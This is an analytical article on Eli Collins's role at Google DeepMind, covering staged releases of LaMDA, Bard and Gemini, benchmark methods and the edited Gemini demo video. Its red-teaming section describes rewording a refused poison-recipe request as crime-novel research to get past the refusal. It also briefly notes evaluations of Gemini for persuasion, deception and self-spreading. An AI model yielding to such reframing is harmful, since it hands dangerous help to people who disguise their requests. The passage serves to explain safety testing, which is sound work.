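# Eli Collins of Google DeepMind on Gemini launches and responsible release

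## Eli Collins's career and role at Google DeepMind

Eli Collins is an engineer and technology executive who became vice president of product at Google DeepMind in April 2023. Google formed the unit that same month by merging two research groups. Google DeepMind builds Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) models, including the Gemini models behind the company's chatbot. Between 2021 and 2025, Collins signed or presented Google's announcements of the conversational model LaMDA, the chatbot Bard, Gemini, the video generator Veo and the image generator Imagen.

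Collins mostly announced what Google's models could do, but the same announcements also covered its safety testing, its practice of opening some models to a few people first, and the hidden watermarks it put in AI-made images and video. He was one of several people who explained these practices. How much weight his explanations deserve depends partly on what his job was, which is harder to determine than his title suggests.

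### From VMware to Accel

Collins earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at New York University and a master's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to the biography in InfoQ's *Eli Collins on Hadoop* (2012). His early academic papers, listed on the computer science index dblp's page *Eli Collins*, date from 2002 to 2006 and cover web pages whose content keeps changing and ways to block attacks that flood a site with traffic.

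Collins dropped out of a doctoral programme to join VMware, then a little-known company, as Ping Li of the venture capital firm Accel recounted in *Welcome, Eli Collins, Accel’s Technologist-in-Residence* (2018). At VMware he worked on ESX, a hypervisor, which is software that divides one physical computer into several separate virtual ones.

He then joined Cloudera as an early employee and stayed for nearly a decade. Cloudera sold businesses software built on Hadoop, an open-source system that splits very large amounts of data across many ordinary computers, each of which processes its own share. By August 2012 Collins was a lead on Cloudera's platform team, and he also sat on the committee that manages Hadoop at the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the code. He became chief technologist and, according to the organisation-chart site The Org, vice president in engineering.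 An interview from that time, Software Engineering Daily's *Cloudera Chief Technologist Eli Collins Discusses Streaming, Batch, Business, and Open-Source*, covered Cloudera's open-source policy and how large competing companies collaborate.

Anyone could download Hadoop and read the code to see what it did. Google has never published Gemini in that way, so outsiders who want to know how Google built or tested it have to rely a good deal on what people like Collins tell them.

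In October 2018 Accel made him its technologist-in-residence, a newly created role. He was to advise the companies Accel had invested in, look into new technologies and give guidance on investments. Li mentioned only one technology by name, cryptocurrency.

### Google and language models

Collins joined Google within the next two and a half years. Neither he nor the company seems to have made public the exact date or his first duties. The earliest clear record of him at Google is from May 2021, when BigDATAwire (2021) named him as its vice president for product management. He and Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, had just announced LaMDA, short for "Language Model for Dialogue Applications".

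LaMDA is a large language model, a program that predicts text. A developer trains such a model on enormous quantities of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until it becomes good at guessing what comes next. Collins and his colleague Sissie Hsiao later described a language model, in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023), as a "prediction engine" that answers a prompt by choosing one word at a time from the words likely to follow.

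If the prompt is "The capital of France is", the model will assign nearly all the probability to "Paris". It adds that word, then repeats the procedure on the longer sentence until the answer ends. (In practice the units are tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) The model doesn't always choose the most likely word because, as Hsiao and Collins pointed out, that wouldn't make for very creative responses. Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether the resulting sentence is true, so a language model can be wrong and still sound confident. Much of the safety work that Collins went on to describe is an attempt to address this and related faults, such as prejudices the model absorbs from its training text.

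Like other language models of the time, LaMDA was built on the Transformer, according to *LaMDA*, Google's 2021 announcement. Google's researchers released this architecture, which learns how the words in a passage relate to one another, in 2017. Unlike the other models, LaMDA was trained on dialogue, which made it better suited to open-ended conversation.

By the Bard announcement in March 2023, Collins's title had changed to "VP, Research", while Hsiao signed as "VP, Product". Four weeks later he had a product title again. He may have been running product work from inside Google's research division, which would fit both titles, but this is a guess. It is safer to conclude that his titles are a poor guide to his daily work.

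### The merger of April 2023

At the start of 2023, Google's two leading AI groups were the Brain team, part of Google Research, and DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and his co-founders had started in 2010 and Google had bought in 2014. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that the two would become a single unit under Hassabis.

Fortune (2023) reported the change as Alphabet's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a message to staff that Google DeepMind published the same day, Hassabis (2023) wrote that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" required the groups to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how they made decisions. He later told the newsletter Big Technology that projects such as Gemini had become so large, in staff and computing power, that it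 made sense to combine the groups. He also thought AI was ready to go into products, which called for a different setup from the exploratory research of five or ten years before.

That second reason explains why the new unit wanted a head of product near the top. Hassabis told staff that Collins would join his "leads team", the executives who worked directly with him, as VP of Product. Ghahramani, who had announced LaMDA with Collins, went to the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would also lead a new scientific board overseeing the unit's research. Collins was not among the five people who would choose the board's members: Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani, the Google research chief Jeff Dean and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

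The appointment put Collins on the product side, in a role close to Hassabis. Hassabis did not specify in the note what Collins could decide in that role or who approves the release of a model.

### What a head of product does

Most people have little use for a model until it is built into a product. For Bard, Google took a lightweight version of LaMDA and added features including a choice of drafts, a button that led to Google Search and a limit on conversation length. Product managers help turn models into products. They tell researchers what users need, and they work out with the teams that run Search, YouTube or Google's cloud business what a new model could do there and what limits it should have.

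*Product Manager, Architectural Advances, Foundational Research*, a Google DeepMind advert for a job well below Collins's level, describes the holder as responsible for getting research breakthroughs into Google's models and products while working alongside the researchers. Google DeepMind's careers pages likewise say that its product teams turn its research into real-world applications. Collins heads those teams, and his largest single concern has been Gemini, which Google DeepMind describes as its core series of models, built to handle text, images, video, audio and code. Google makes several versions at a time, some larger and more capable, others faster and cheaper to run. It also uses the name Gemini for the chatbot app that replaced Bard.

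Product work involves trade-offs over safety. Tulsee Doshi, another product executive at the unit, described one in Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). When a user raises a delicate topic, the model can decline to answer, give a careful answer, or go too far. A model that always declines is useless in practice, and safe only in a narrow sense. Her teams try to strike the right balance, and they also test for newer problems such as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Doshi was describing her own work three years after Collins's appointment, but anyone in the job faces the same dilemma.

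Two practices help a developer find that point. One is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. A tester might ask for a poison recipe, get a refusal, ask again while pretending to write a crime novel, and note which wording got through. The developers then retrain the model or add a filter, and the tester tries again. Red teaming is a good way to find faults, but it is poor evidence that none are left, because a small group of testers will never think of everything that millions of users will type.

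Developers therefore also use staged release. They give the model first to a few users, or release a weaker version, and widen access as testing and feedback come in. In the tightest form, a private preview, only invited or waitlisted people can use the model. Google offered its video generator Veo to selected creators through a waitlist in May 2024, as it announced in *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*. If something goes wrong at that stage, fewer people encounter it. The method's weakness is that it depends on what the developer does about the faults early users find, which outsiders rarely see.

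As a head of product, Collins has reason to want the launch to go ahead, because early users supply the feedback that improves a model and his employer wants more users. That doesn't make his statements about caution false.

Collins should not get the credit or the blame for every launch he announced. Google Research's *Tris Warkentin*, an official biography, credits Warkentin with launching Bard and Imagen while he led the Brain team's product managers. Google's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, another official biography, says Kavukcuoglu leads both the development of Google DeepMind's generative models and their integration into Google's products. Collins may have had decisive influence over some launches, but nobody has said so publicly.

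### What he has put his name to

The public record of Collins's views is thin and comes mostly from Google. It consists mainly of a few company blog posts from 2021 to 2025 and remarks that reporters recorded at press briefings. Long interviews from his Google years are rare. His interviews with InfoQ and Software Engineering Daily are longer, but they date from his time at Cloudera and are about data systems.

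The posts differ in how much they reveal about Collins. He signed the LaMDA and Bard announcements with a colleague, so it is unclear which of them wrote a given sentence, or whether either did, since companies routinely pass such texts through their communications staff. Hsiao and Collins also wrote that Bard itself had provided an outline and suggested edits for its announcement. A post he signed alone is better evidence of what he was prepared to stand behind, though it is still an official statement. The latest of these, *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025), introduced new versions of Veo and Imagen on 20 May 2025. His byline was "VP, Google DeepMind".

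The dblp index also lists Collins as one of many authors on the 2024 Gemini 1.5 report and one of 34 on *Live Music Models*, an August 2025 paper on AI systems that generate music. Author lists that long show very little about what any one person contributed, so a technical claim in the Gemini report is no more Collins's than any other listed author's. Promises that Google, Pichai or Hassabis made in their own names call for even more caution, because they are evidence of the company policy Collins worked under rather than statements of his own.

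### His position since 2025

The music paper is Collins's most recent appearance in this record. Fast Company Middle East described Doshi as DeepMind's product VP in May 2026, but that isn't strong evidence that Doshi succeeded him. Large companies have many vice presidents, and Google Cloud's speaker biography, *David Thacker*, also gives Thacker the title of Vice President of Product at Google DeepMind.

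On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up the daily running of the unit to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to his and Pichai's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president. He reports directly to Pichai but does not have Hassabis's former title of chief executive (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* named several people who were leaving to start a company with Dean, including Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at the unit. Collins was not on that list, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned him.

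Neither Google nor Collins appears to have said publicly what post he holds now. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, the Gemini app and the developer teams, so Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for keeping any commitment Collins made about Gemini on Google's behalf.

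## His case for releasing AI models in stages

In most of his commitments, Collins said Google would let a few people use a model first and more people later. He appears not to have explained his reasons in one place, but gave them across two announcements he signed with colleagues and a few remarks to reporters. Together they make a decent argument, though he left some of the steps unstated.

### The argument

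His case starts from the limits of testing inside a company. In the March 2023 post on Bard, Hsiao and Collins wrote that Google had learned a lot by testing the chatbot, and that "the next critical step" in improving it was to get feedback from more people. Calling that step critical suggests that Google's own testers didn't catch every fault, though they didn't write that.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. If a hundred testers hold twenty conversations each, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them will see it. If the company then lets in 10,000 people from a waitlist, and they chat as much as the testers did, the fault will turn up about twenty times. With ten million users, it will turn up about 20,000 times.

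Collins doesn't seem to have argued in public for keeping the first group small. In his posts, he explains why Google wanted more users but says much less about why it limited their number. His colleague Ghahramani came closer to making that argument. In an MIT Technology Review article, reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch as *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), he said of access to Bard that Google would "ramp it up over time based on that feedback". He also said the company was mindful of all that could go wrong.

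The last step in the argument is that a more capable model needs more checking before most people get it. Collins said something close to this about the largest Gemini model in December 2023. He didn't say why, but presumably it is because a stronger model is more useful to someone with bad intentions, and because people will trust it with questions whose answers they can't check.

A staged release is a compromise between getting feedback from more people and limiting the risk of harm, so a lot depends on when the company moves to the next stage. Collins does not seem to have offered a rule for deciding this, such as an error rate the model has to get below.

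### LaMDA, May 2021

Collins's earliest known statement on the risks of language models is in the LaMDA announcement of 18 May 2021, which he signed with Ghahramani. Google warned that such models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. It added that people can misuse a model even if its developer has carefully vetted the training text. The second warning matters more for staged release, because if vetting the text can't prevent misuse, a developer also has to think about who gets the model and what they can do with it. Collins and Ghahramani did not draw that conclusion.

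They wrote that Google had "scrutinized LaMDA at every step of its development" and promised that it would keep doing so as it put conversational abilities into more products. They did not say who had done the scrutinising or what they had found. They also admitted that language models often get facts wrong, and said Google was looking into ways to make LaMDA's answers correct as well as compelling.

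At that point LaMDA was still in research and development, and Google was using it internally, Pichai told the company's developer conference, according to VentureBeat. Months later Google had still not decided which product would get LaMDA first, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he told The Washington Post he believed the model was sentient.

### Bard, March 2023

Google first gave Bard to a small group of hand-picked "trusted testers", Liedtke (2023) reported in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*. According to KMWorld's *Google announces Bard AI in response to ChatGPT*, Google chose the lightweight LaMDA because a smaller model needs much less computing power, so more people could use it and send feedback. The smaller model may also have been safer, but Google didn't give that as its reason.

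On 21 March 2023 Hsiao and Collins opened a waitlist to people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Google would not say how many it would admit. Bard's design was cautious as well:

- The cap on exchanges was there to keep Bard "helpful and on topic", Hsiao and Collins wrote. SecurityInfoWatch gave a blunter explanation, which is that language models are more likely to go off the rails the longer a conversation runs, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently done in public.
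- Hsiao and Collins presented the drafts as a choice of starting points. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director, added that a single answer looks more authoritative than it should.
- Google turned off Bard's ability to write computer code, according to De Vynck and Tiku, in *Google’s catch-up game on AI continues with Bard launch*, a Washington Post article. Bard also refused to give medical advice.

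Hsiao and Collins included one of Bard's mistakes in the announcement. When asked for easy indoor plants, Bard had given the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. Google also deliberately included the same kind of error in its demonstration for reporters. This was candid and also prudent, because in February a wrong answer in Google's own publicity for Bard had contributed to a one-day fall of nearly 8% in Alphabet's shares, which cut the company's market value by about $100 billion.

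Another error came up unplanned while Collins was showing Bard to a reporter. When asked for the maximum load of a particular washing machine, Bard gave three wrong figures, then the right one when the reporter repeated the question. "Clearly the model is hallucinating the load capacity," Collins said in The Verge's *Google opens early access to its ChatGPT rival Bard*. He said such errors were one reason Bard was an early experiment.

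The washing machine error is also a problem for his argument. The Verge pointed out that a user could not have told the right figure from the wrong ones without checking something like the machine's manual. People can only report errors they notice, and a confident, plausible falsehood is easy to miss. Someone who deliberately gets a dangerous recipe from a chatbot will not report it either. A limited release is therefore a good way to find odd or offensive answers, but a much worse way to find the errors and misuse that Collins and Ghahramani warned of in 2021. To find those, a developer has to check answers against reliable sources and look for misuse itself.

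On 10 May 2023, fifty days after the waitlist opened, Hsiao (2023) announced in *What's ahead for Bard* that Google was removing it and opening Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. She said Google wanted more people to try Bard and share their feedback, which is much the same reason she and Collins had given for the waitlist stage. She credited three changes to feedback: more precise citations, a dark colour scheme and easier ways to export code, of which only the citations have much to do with accuracy.

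Google had also recently moved Bard to PaLM 2, which Hsiao described as far more capable, and Bard could now write code. So the waitlisted users had spent part of those fifty days testing a weaker system than the one Google then offered to most of the world. Google may have tested PaLM 2 thoroughly in other ways, but if a more capable model needs more checking before wide access, the switch was a reason to keep the waitlist a little longer.

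### Gemini, December 2023 to February 2024

Google released Gemini 1.0 in stages, by model size. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced three versions in *Introducing Gemini* on 6 December 2023. That day, Nano, the smallest, went into the Pixel 8 Pro phone, and Pro, the middle one, went into Bard in English in more than 170 countries and territories. Google limited Ultra, the largest, to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts while it completed "extensive trust and safety checks", including red teaming by outside parties.

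At the time of the launch, Collins mentioned to reporters red teaming by outsiders and the need to "up the bar on the sort of quality and safety checking". WIRED noted that he gave no specifics. This is his clearest known statement on checking more capable models more strictly, but it is hard to assess because he didn't say what the old bar was or how far Google had raised it.

Hassabis and Pichai openly stated the premise Collins had only implied when they wrote that Google was working with outside experts to find "blindspots" in its own evaluations. They also listed research into whether Gemini could help with cyberattacks, persuade people or act autonomously. In Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, Hassabis described Ultra as "kind of in beta", partly for safety checks and partly to see how else Google could fine-tune it. The interviewer had asked Collins earlier that day whether Gemini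 had shown any novel capabilities, and Collins had basically told him to stay tuned. Hassabis expected some to emerge and said the Ultra testing was partly meant to find them. A developer that doesn't yet know everything its model can do has a good reason not to give it to everyone.

Ultra came out on 8 February 2024, about nine weeks after the announcement, for subscribers paying $19.99 a month in more than 150 countries and territories. According to *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024), Google had first finished extensive checks, including external red teaming. But Google had promised Ultra for "early next year" while the checks were still going on. It is unclear from the launch post whether Google met that schedule because the testers found nothing serious, because it fixed what they found in time, or because it was reluctant to miss a date it had announced.

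Users soon found faults that the testing had not prevented. According to *Context Is Everything*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's posting of memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society, and the model answered that it was difficult to say. Google also paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people that month. Collins was evidently right that the public finds things testers miss. But these users were not a small early group, so the staged release had not caught the faults before Gemini reached a wider public.

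A week after Ultra's release, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in a private preview for a limited number of developers and business customers. The model had a standard context window of 128,000 tokens, and selected testers could try up to one million, enough for an hour of video or more than 700,000 words, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024). Vinyals, who presented it to reporters, called it as capable as Ultra. Collins's argument would recommend a limited start for such a model, but The Stack reported that Google limited the longer window because it was still working on speed, computing needs and the user experience. Collins does not appear to have commented publicly on this release.

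| Launch | First users | Wider access | Reason Google gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, May 2021 | Google staff | A lightweight version, through Bard in 2023 | Still in research and development |
| Bard, February and March 2023 | Hand-picked testers, then a US and UK waitlist | Over 180 countries and territories from 10 May 2023 | Feedback would improve it |
| Gemini 1.0 Nano and Pro, December 2023 | Pixel 8 Pro owners (Nano) and Bard users (Pro) | Developers and businesses from 13 December (Pro) | Not held back for further checks |
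| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | Selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts | Paying subscribers from 8 February 2024 | Safety checks and further tuning |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Selected developers and businesses | Paid tiers planned, starting at 128,000 tokens | Speed, computing needs and user experience (million-token window) |

### Competition and the staff warnings

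Critics thought Google was timing its 2023 launches in response to its rivals. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft had put similar technology into Bing the following February. Collins told De Vynck and Tiku that the recent interest in the field would not influence Google's plans. "We’re pretty much marching down that path that we were on," he said, and described that path as working out how to deploy the technology responsibly at scale.

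This is hard to believe given what Bloomberg reported a month later, in an article that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg had spoken to 18 current and former workers and seen internal documents. Employees said that by December 2022, senior leaders had declared a competitive "code red", become more willing to take risks, and decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment.

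That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release. She said child safety still had to reach 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

Shortly before the launch, Google asked its staff to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would end in a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had begged the company not to launch, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. The error Hsiao and Collins described in the launch post was a misnamed houseplant, which would have given readers a much milder idea of what could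 go wrong. It is not known whether either of them had seen the reports about planes and diving, but people at Google had.

People familiar with the matter said that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She did not name those leaders, so it is unclear whether Collins, then a vice president in research, was among them. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI principles. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than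 competing chatbots.

Other evidence suggests Google was cautious. A longer version of the Washington Post article, in the Sun Journal, described Google as moving more carefully than its rivals, which frustrated some of its staff. Google put Bard on a separate website and did not promote it prominently through Search. It also launched Bard without the ability to write code, which ChatGPT had, and probably would not have done so if it cared only about catching up.

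Competition very likely determined when Bard came out, and caution had some influence on its form. Google's use of the staged release is more worrying. Bloomberg's sources said reviewers had concluded that Bard wasn't ready, and by Gennai's own account, leaders responded by launching it in a limited form. Used this way, a limited release becomes a reason to release a model that would otherwise have had to wait. That can be defensible if the limits stay until someone has dealt with the reviewers' objections. Google dropped the waitlist seven weeks after the launch, and Hsiao did not mention any such objections when she announced the change.

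Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company pushed her out in 2021, had a similar complaint about the word "experiment". She called it a PR trick that lets large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding accountability if something goes wrong. Collins and Hsiao used the word repeatedly at the launch, but it was also an accurate warning to users.

### Launch review since then

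In 2023, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except in its cloud business and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. The company now describes a much more formal system. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and separate expert reviews cover the applications Google builds with those models.

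Google also says it phases the global expansion of models and products, to leave time for safety work on different languages and regions. Unlike the Bard waitlist, which limited the number of people within a country, this approach could let everyone in one country use a model on its first day. After launch, Google looks for faults and misuse in user feedback, usage logs and social media posts. The logs should help it find faults that nobody reports, at least where it knows what to look for.

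Google has also become more specific about outside testing. In 2023 Pichai and Hassabis named none of the experts testing Gemini. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK government's AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from the companies Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. One of Google's internal red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

Pichai and Hassabis wrote in 2023 that Gemini had the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date, and Google made almost the same claim for Gemini 3. Both claims can be true, since a company can test each model more than the last, but neither establishes how much testing is enough. In the report, Google does not say who sits on the Launch Review forum, what a model must do to pass, or whether the forum has ever rejected one.

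## How far outsiders could check the claims made for Gemini

When Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, only the company and its chosen testers could use Ultra, the largest version. Everyone else had to rely on Google's scores, demonstrations and description of its own safety tests.

Collins told reporters at the launch briefing that Gemini led on 30 of 32 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. He also said that Pro, the middle version, beat GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free ChatGPT, on six of eight benchmarks. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, credits him as "Lead, Product", which means he was responsible for the product team throughout the project. Other people led evaluation and safety, so he may have had no part in choosing the tests or deciding which results to publish.

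### The benchmark counts

The claim about Pro holds up. In the technical report, Google gave scores for Pro and GPT-3.5 on eight text benchmarks. Pro was ahead on six and slightly behind on competition mathematics (32.6% to 34.1%) and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense (84.7% to 85.5%). Developers could use Pro from 13 December, so outsiders could run the public tests themselves within a week of the launch.

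The count of 30 is less reliable. Google credited Ultra with wins on ten of twelve text benchmarks, all nine image benchmarks, all six video benchmarks and all five speech benchmarks. But later in the same report, Google wrote that it had not yet tested Ultra on audio. The five speech wins were Pro's, and Google expected Ultra to do better.

Two of the image wins also depend on leaving out PaLI-X, an older Google model. PaLI-X had scored 86.1% on questions about photographs, against Ultra's 77.8%, and was also ahead on science diagrams. Google reasonably argued that the comparison was unequal because it had fine-tuned PaLI-X for those tests, training it further on similar questions. Google listed no earlier score for one of the video wins, which was on captions in Chinese.

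Without the speech tests and the Chinese captions, and with the two image tests counted as losses, Ultra led on 22 of the remaining 26 tests. That is still a strong result. A patient reader could work out this count from Google's tables but couldn't check the scores in them.

### How the method decided the winner

The most famous of the 30 wins was on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Google reported that Ultra scored 90.04%, which made it the first model to pass the 89.8% that the test's creators gave for human experts. Ultra beat GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, with some ways of putting the questions but not with others.

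In the usual method, 5-shot prompting, the tester shows the model five sample questions with their answers, then asks a new question and takes the one answer it gives. GPT-4 scored 86.4% this way and Ultra 83.7%.

Google used a longer procedure for its headline figure. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and does this 32 times for each question. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the tester takes the most common one. Otherwise, the tester takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without writing out its reasoning.

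Suppose the required agreement is 60%. If 24 of the 32 answers (75%) are B, the model's answer is B. If only 14 (44%) are B, the tester uses the answer the model gave without reasoning, which might be C. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using a separate set of questions. With this procedure, Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3%.

In an appendix, Google also gave results for two simpler methods:

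| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 |
| Most probable answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4, barely |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | About 87.3% | GPT-4 |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra |

So Ultra led under only one of the four methods, the one the Gemini team had devised. The fallback added five points to Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's, probably because Ultra's answer without reasoning was often right when its reasoned answers disagreed with one another.

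Google applied the procedure to both models and printed the 5-shot scores in the same table. Its promotional web page was less fair, comparing Ultra's 90.0% from the long procedure with GPT-4's 86.4% from 5-shot prompting, though Google added a note that the prompting techniques differed. This made Ultra's lead 3.6 points, compared with 2.7 when both models used the long procedure.

*Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, called Gemini's MMLU result misleading because most MMLU scores were 5-shot and GPT-4 was better by that measure. The article also mistakenly said Google had used 32 examples, when it had used 32 attempts at each question. The criticism is fair as it applies to the comparison with GPT-4, but neither method is much like ordinary use, because people usually get one answer from a chatbot and don't supply five solved problems first.

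The scoring method didn't always affect which model won. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt and 62.4% with a vote among 32 attempts, both above the 56.8% scored by OpenAI's model. Pichai and Hassabis used the 59.4% figure in the launch post.

The bigger problem was that nobody outside Google could test Ultra without the company's permission. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, so Google could run its own tests on it in November 2023 and fill in scores that OpenAI hadn't published. The Conversation pointed out at the time that outsiders could not validate the Ultra results because Google had not released the model.

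Even with access to the model, outsiders couldn't have been sure that Gemini's scores reflected its ability. If test questions, or closely related text, get into a model's training data, its score will overstate its ability. Google looked for such leaks and withheld at least one result because of what it found. It also tried a small amount of extra training on web pages linked to the HellaSwag test, which raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, above GPT-4's published 95.3%. Google was honest enough to report the score without this training, 87.8%, as its main result, although it was lower than GPT-4's. The difference shows how easily a little training data can reverse a ranking. Outsiders can't inspect Gemini's training data to repeat Google's check for leaks.

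### The "Hands-on" video

Google released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" with the launch, and it had a million views within about a day. In the video, a person draws a duck while Gemini comments aloud, first on a squiggle and then on the finished bird. Gemini also follows a ball of paper under moving cups and recognises a game from hand gestures. It appeared to be able to see live video and hold a spoken conversation about it.

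Parmy Olson of Bloomberg was the first to report that this wasn't what had happened. Google told her that it had taken still frames from the footage and typed the prompts. The note under the video on YouTube, which Android Authority reproduced, disclosed only that Google had reduced the delay and shortened Gemini's answers. Olson thought Google was showing off to distract people from the fact that Gemini was still behind OpenAI's models.

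TechCrunch compared the video with a blog post in which Google had published some of the real prompts. In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures, and Gemini says it knows the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. Google had actually given the model all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and hinted that it was a game. In another scene, a voice asks whether drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order. In the typed prompt, Google also told the model to consider the distance from the sun. For the cup game, Google had first explained the task and shown the model how to do it.

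Vinyals replied on social media that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. He also published a sequence in which the model ordered the planets without the hint about distance, though his instructions told the model it was an expert on planets. Hsiao defended the video more strongly on stage, saying, "The video is completely real. All the prompts and the model responses are real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She added that Google had shortened parts and disclosed this.

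Hsiao's defence doesn't work because, although Gemini does seem to have produced the answers, the spoken questions were not always the ones Google had typed, and the hints helped make the tasks solvable. Vinyals's defence is better, because a video of what a future product might look like is a normal kind of advertisement, but Google should have labelled it as one. TechCrunch also noted that Google had not told viewers whether they were watching Pro or Ultra.

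Outsiders could at least uncover this, because Google had published enough of the prompts. The video's description linked to the blog post, but most viewers would never have opened it, and the post did not explain the duck scene.

According to WIRED, Google also showed reporters a demonstration of this kind at the launch briefing. Collins does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute.

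Two months later, Vinyals was more open about the demonstrations of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fortune (2024) reported that, in answer to journalists, he implied Google may have chosen them over less successful attempts. He also said the model invented information at a rate "no better or worse" than earlier Gemini models, but he gave no figure. To judge the demonstrations and the comparison, the public would need to know how many attempts failed and how often the model invented information.

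### Safety results for Gemini 1.0

Google's 62-page technical report has about four pages on safety and responsible release, which describe three kinds of test. The developers ran some during training to improve the model. A group outside the development team ran others at major milestones, using questions kept out of the training data. Outside partners designed and ran their own tests and reported the results to Google DeepMind.

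Google published a few numbers, all for Pro:

- Human raters preferred Pro's answers on safety to those of PaLM 2, Google's previous model, 68.5% of the time.
- Training aimed at accuracy cut the share of factually wrong answers on one set of questions from 7.9% to 3.4%.
- The same training raised the share of unanswerable questions on which Pro correctly admitted it couldn't answer from zero to about 69%.

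These figures are useful, but people outside Google could not see the questions, and a model that is safer than its predecessor may still not be safe enough. Google gave no results from its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological hazards, and did not say what its outside partners had found. Model cards are documents on what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. Google described its own as internal documentation that could inform what it told the public.

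In March 2024, the month after Ultra's release, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published some results in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They had tried out new tests on Gemini 1.0 in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, whether a model could spread and sustain itself, and whether it could reason about itself and its situation. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

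This disclosure let other researchers criticise the methods, but it came too late to help anyone judge Ultra before its release. When Ultra came out, the public also lacked the policy they could have compared these results with. The first version of that policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for spotting and managing severe risks from its most capable models, dates from 17 May 2024.

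### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House, to the G7 and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, Google had committed to publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being transparent about its risk assessments.

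A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that the documents were "forthcoming", an answer the spokesperson had first given Fortune a week earlier. It may well have been true, but critics wanted to see the results, and they couldn't check an assurance that tests had taken place.

In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, published on 16 April 2025, Google said it would release a detailed technical report only after making the 2.5 series generally available. It would publish reports on dangerous capabilities separately, at regular intervals. Under this policy, the public would get the fullest account of a model after the time when that account was most useful, and a model could have a great many users while Google still called it a preview.

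Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found the model card meagre and worrying. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

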